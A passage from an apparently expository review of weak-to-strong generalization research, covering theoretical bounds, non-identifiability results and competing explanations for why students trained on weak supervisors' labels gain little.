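In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the correct answers, but the student starts with a higher prior on the correct answers. Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the correct answers, and each wrong label that the heuristics predict doubles the odds in favor of the heuristics. After ten such labels the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the heuristics. A larger student may start with a stronger prior on the correct answers and so take longer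 to switch.

Halving the weight of each weak label would only double the number of labels needed to cause the switch. To prevent the switch, the total weight of the labels would have to stay below some limit, however many labels there were.

The calculation assumes that the student can represent the supervisor's heuristics, which greater size doesn't guarantee. Reproducing another system exactly, including its quirks, can take far more capacity than doing the same task well, and today's students may have much less capacity than that requires. A student far more capable than its supervisor, or one that saw many of the supervisor's outputs in pretraining, might quickly learn to reproduce it, and the trend that Burns and colleagues found would then reverse. Models supervised by humans are likely to have seen many such outputs, since pretraining data consist largely of human writing.

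A capable enough student will learn its supervisor's systematic mistakes, but the models in these experiments learn them only partly. Naive training already avoids many mistakes that a perfect imitator would copy, which leaves less for other methods to correct.

### Correction by neighbouring examples

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can correct mistakes that are fully determined by the input. The explanation depends on wrongly labeled inputs having correctly labeled neighbours. A student that tends to give similar inputs the same answer can't reproduce the wrong labels without also getting many of those neighbours wrong, so correct answers may fit the labels better overall.

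In their example, the supervisor is a pair of rules that label a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce the rules perfectly, mistakes included, by giving those two words large weights and ignoring the rest. A linear classifier on SentenceBERT, a model that represents whole sentences by meaning, did better than the rules and also gave reasonable answers for texts that contain neither word.

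Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let *α* be the supervisor's error rate on inputs of one class, and *d* the share of them on which the student disagrees with the weak label. The expansion constant *c* measures how well the correctly labeled inputs surround the wrongly labeled ones. Any large enough group containing a fraction *u* of the correctly labeled inputs must have neighbours that make up more than *cu* of the wrongly labeled ones. If the student always gives neighbours the same answer, and *d* isn't too large, then

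student's error ≤ *d* + *α*(1 − 1.5*c*).

With *α* = 0.3, *d* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.8, the student's error is at most 14%, less than half the supervisor's. With *c* = 0.2, the bound is 41%, so it does not guarantee any improvement. The full theorem adds a penalty for inputs whose neighbours get different answers, and another version requires consistency only on average.

Noisy-label theory doesn't capture this effect because it models mistakes as random, and a fixed supervisor's mistakes are not. Lang and colleagues show that in their two-word example, an earlier bound for rule-based labels reduces to 4*α*(1 − *α*) on the inputs the rules cover. With 30% wrong labels, the bound guarantees only that the student's error is at most 84%.

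A mistake that is regular for the supervisor can still be hard for the student to fit. For example, if the supervisor misreads a certain phrase but the student represents texts by meaning, the mislabeled texts may be scattered among correctly labeled ones. Correction and neighbour-based filters both fail when the mistakes fill a whole region of the student's representation, as when the supervisor gets nearly every question of one kind wrong.

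Naive training can correct errors in the weak labels without any special method, which may be why EleutherAI's neighbour-based filters added nothing. Lang and colleagues mention a similar result for labels from hand-written rules, where most methods for combining the rules don't significantly beat a majority vote once a classifier has trained on the labels.

### What the labels cannot reveal

If mistakes do survive this correction, the weak labels may not contain enough information to find them. Li and Cai prove this with the example mentioned in the section on debiasing, where the same data fit two sets of correct answers. Let *u*, *z* and *v* be independent quantities that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor's label is

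2*u* + *z* + *v*.

The student can represent *u* and *z* but not *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. Whether dropping *v* helps depends on the correct answer.

| Correct answer | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| *u*/2 + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −*u*/2 − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 |

In the first row, *v* was a correct part of the label that the student lost, and in the second it was part of the error. Both cases have the same inputs, weak labels and trained student, so any rule that chooses between student and supervisor without correct labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, even if it uses any number of additional trained students.

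A few correct labels can be enough to settle decisions of this kind. In simulations with between 2 and 256 such decisions, Li and Cai measured how many correct labels kept the chance of any wrong decision at 10%. The number stayed near 100 when one missing fact settled every decision, but rose from 175 to 749 as the number of decisions grew when each depended on a separate fact. Their theory covers linear students with squared error, and all their experiments are synthetic, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how many correct labels fine-tuning a language model would need.

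Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion about language models in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. In their framework, a model's answers are a mixture of several hidden "concepts", such as different styles or ways of reasoning. Adapting the model to a task changes only how often it uses each concept, and the weak labels give biased evidence about how often it should use each one.

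One paper treats weak training as fitting a compromise between the weak labels and the strong model's original outputs. Both are biased with respect to the task, and the paper gives a lower bound on the student's error in terms of the two biases. This bound doesn't shrink as the data grow, so the estimate is statistically inconsistent, meaning it doesn't converge to the right answer.

An alternative is label refinement, in which the strong model sees some weakly labeled examples in its prompt and writes new labels for training. This is also inconsistent, because the model will sometimes infer the wrong concept from the prompt. If it does so 10% of the time, 10% of the new labels come from the wrong concept, no matter how many questions it answers.

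Somerstep and colleagues find an idealized procedure that converges to the right answer, though they doubt it is practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning. It needs both the weak labels and the strong model's original outputs, since neither is sufficient alone. The argument about regular mistakes therefore applies to methods that rely only on the labels. A method that also uses the student's prior knowledge can succeed if its assumptions about that knowledge are right, as the noise channel with EM did on chat preferences.

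The retraining method of Liu, Dong and Lei also relies on what the student knows. It uses a robust loss, but only on the examples where the student is most confident.

### Rival explanations

The small gains could have other causes, and each would lead us to expect different results.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The student learns the supervisor's regular mistakes | Methods help with random errors but not with the supervisor's own, unless they use other information |
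| Naive training already elicits most of what the student knows | Naive students come close to the ceiling, and no method improves them much |
| Researchers tuned the methods poorly | Further tuning of the same methods brings large gains |
| The gap between the two models was too small | Gains grow with the gap |
| Nobody had trustworthy validation labels | Gains appear when correct labels guide the choice of settings |

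In the original experiments, the confidence loss greatly raised the largest students' PGR without adding any ground-truth labels, so naive training had left much of what those students knew unused. This result doesn't fit EleutherAI's suggestion that naive training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also provides evidence against it at EleutherAI's own scale. The paper reports 180 training runs with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion, all using the confidence loss. Average accuracy was 75.1% for the untrained students, 79.2% for the supervisors, 82.5% for the trained students and 86.3% for the ceilings. On questions that the ceiling got right and the supervisor got wrong, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time. These questions are about a tenth of the total, calculated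 from the averages, so the student's errors on them lower its accuracy by nearly three points.

Part of that loss may arise because a ceiling model can learn new things from its correct labels, rather than from a failure of elicitation. The student also learned new things. It was right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which the paper attributes to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. A method that discards weak labels whenever they conflict with the student's predictions would lose this benefit.

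Burns and colleagues also found that naive training can leave substantial room for improvement in reward modelling. They first trained students to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which reply people preferred. This raised PGR by 0.10 to 0.20, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the best point, it raised PGR to 0.30–0.40, compared with about 0.10 for naive training.

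In the other experiment, the researchers used correct labels to train linear probes on the model's activations for a subset of the NLP tasks. A probe on the original model was 72% accurate on average, while full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe, the probe's accuracy was 78%, noticeably higher than the naive student's own accuracy. Weak training had made the correct answers easier to recover from the activations, even though the student often didn't give those answers itself. But the researchers needed correct labels to recover them, as one would expect if the student had learned the task and the supervisor's mistakes together.

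Poor tuning is harder to rule out, but two Anthropic researchers spent a week tuning and reached a PGR of only 0.23. The automated search did far better, but it also produced new methods and scored every attempt against correct answers, so its success is not evidence that better tuning alone would have been enough.

The size of the gap matters for the confidence loss, but it can't explain small gains in general, because the automated search found large gains with a student of only 4 billion parameters.

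The best evidence on validation labels comes from research on labels produced by hand-written rules. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested ordinary fine-tuning and four more elaborate methods, which reweight examples, correct labels or train the model on its own predictions. They used RoBERTa, a small language model, on eight English datasets. With correct validation labels, every method beat the weak labels, and some of the elaborate ones beat ordinary fine-tuning. With weak validation labels, the methods barely improved on the weak labels, and the settings chosen using those validation labels were no better than random ones.

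The correct labels were also more useful for training than for validation. On most of the datasets, a model trained directly on a little more than ten correct examples per class beat the elaborate methods. When every method could continue training on the correct examples, the elaborate ones barely beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels and then on correct ones, even with as few as five correct examples per class.

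These results only partly carry over to weak-to-strong experiments, where naive students often beat their supervisors even when only weak labels determine the stopping point. Correct validation labels also helped naive training more than they helped the confidence loss, so they would have narrowed the gap between the two methods. A lack of correct validation labels can therefore better explain why students fall short of the ceiling than why one method barely beats another.

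The lack of correct validation labels is partly the same problem as the student learning the weak supervisor's mistakes, because a weakly labeled validation set favors settings that make the student copy those mistakes.

Comparing kinds of error best separates the explanations. In the experiments on f-divergences, the losses performed about equally on ordinary weak labels and differed clearly only after Yao and colleagues inverted some labels at random. The models, tuning and validation procedure were the same, so they can't account for the difference. We would expect this result if robust losses can discount random errors but not mistakes the student has learned. Learned mistakes are therefore the best-supported general explanation, although the gap between the models and the lack of correct validation labels clearly contribute in some experiments.

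If this is right, a student should gain most when its own mistakes differ from its supervisor's, because its prior knowledge then contradicts the wrong labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measured how much the two models' mistakes overlapped before training, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. The greater the overlap, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the models. After controlling for those differences, it falls to −0.35 but remains statistically significant.

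The same paper compared 130 language models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more. If that trend continues, future students will have less independent knowledge to correct the models that supervise them.
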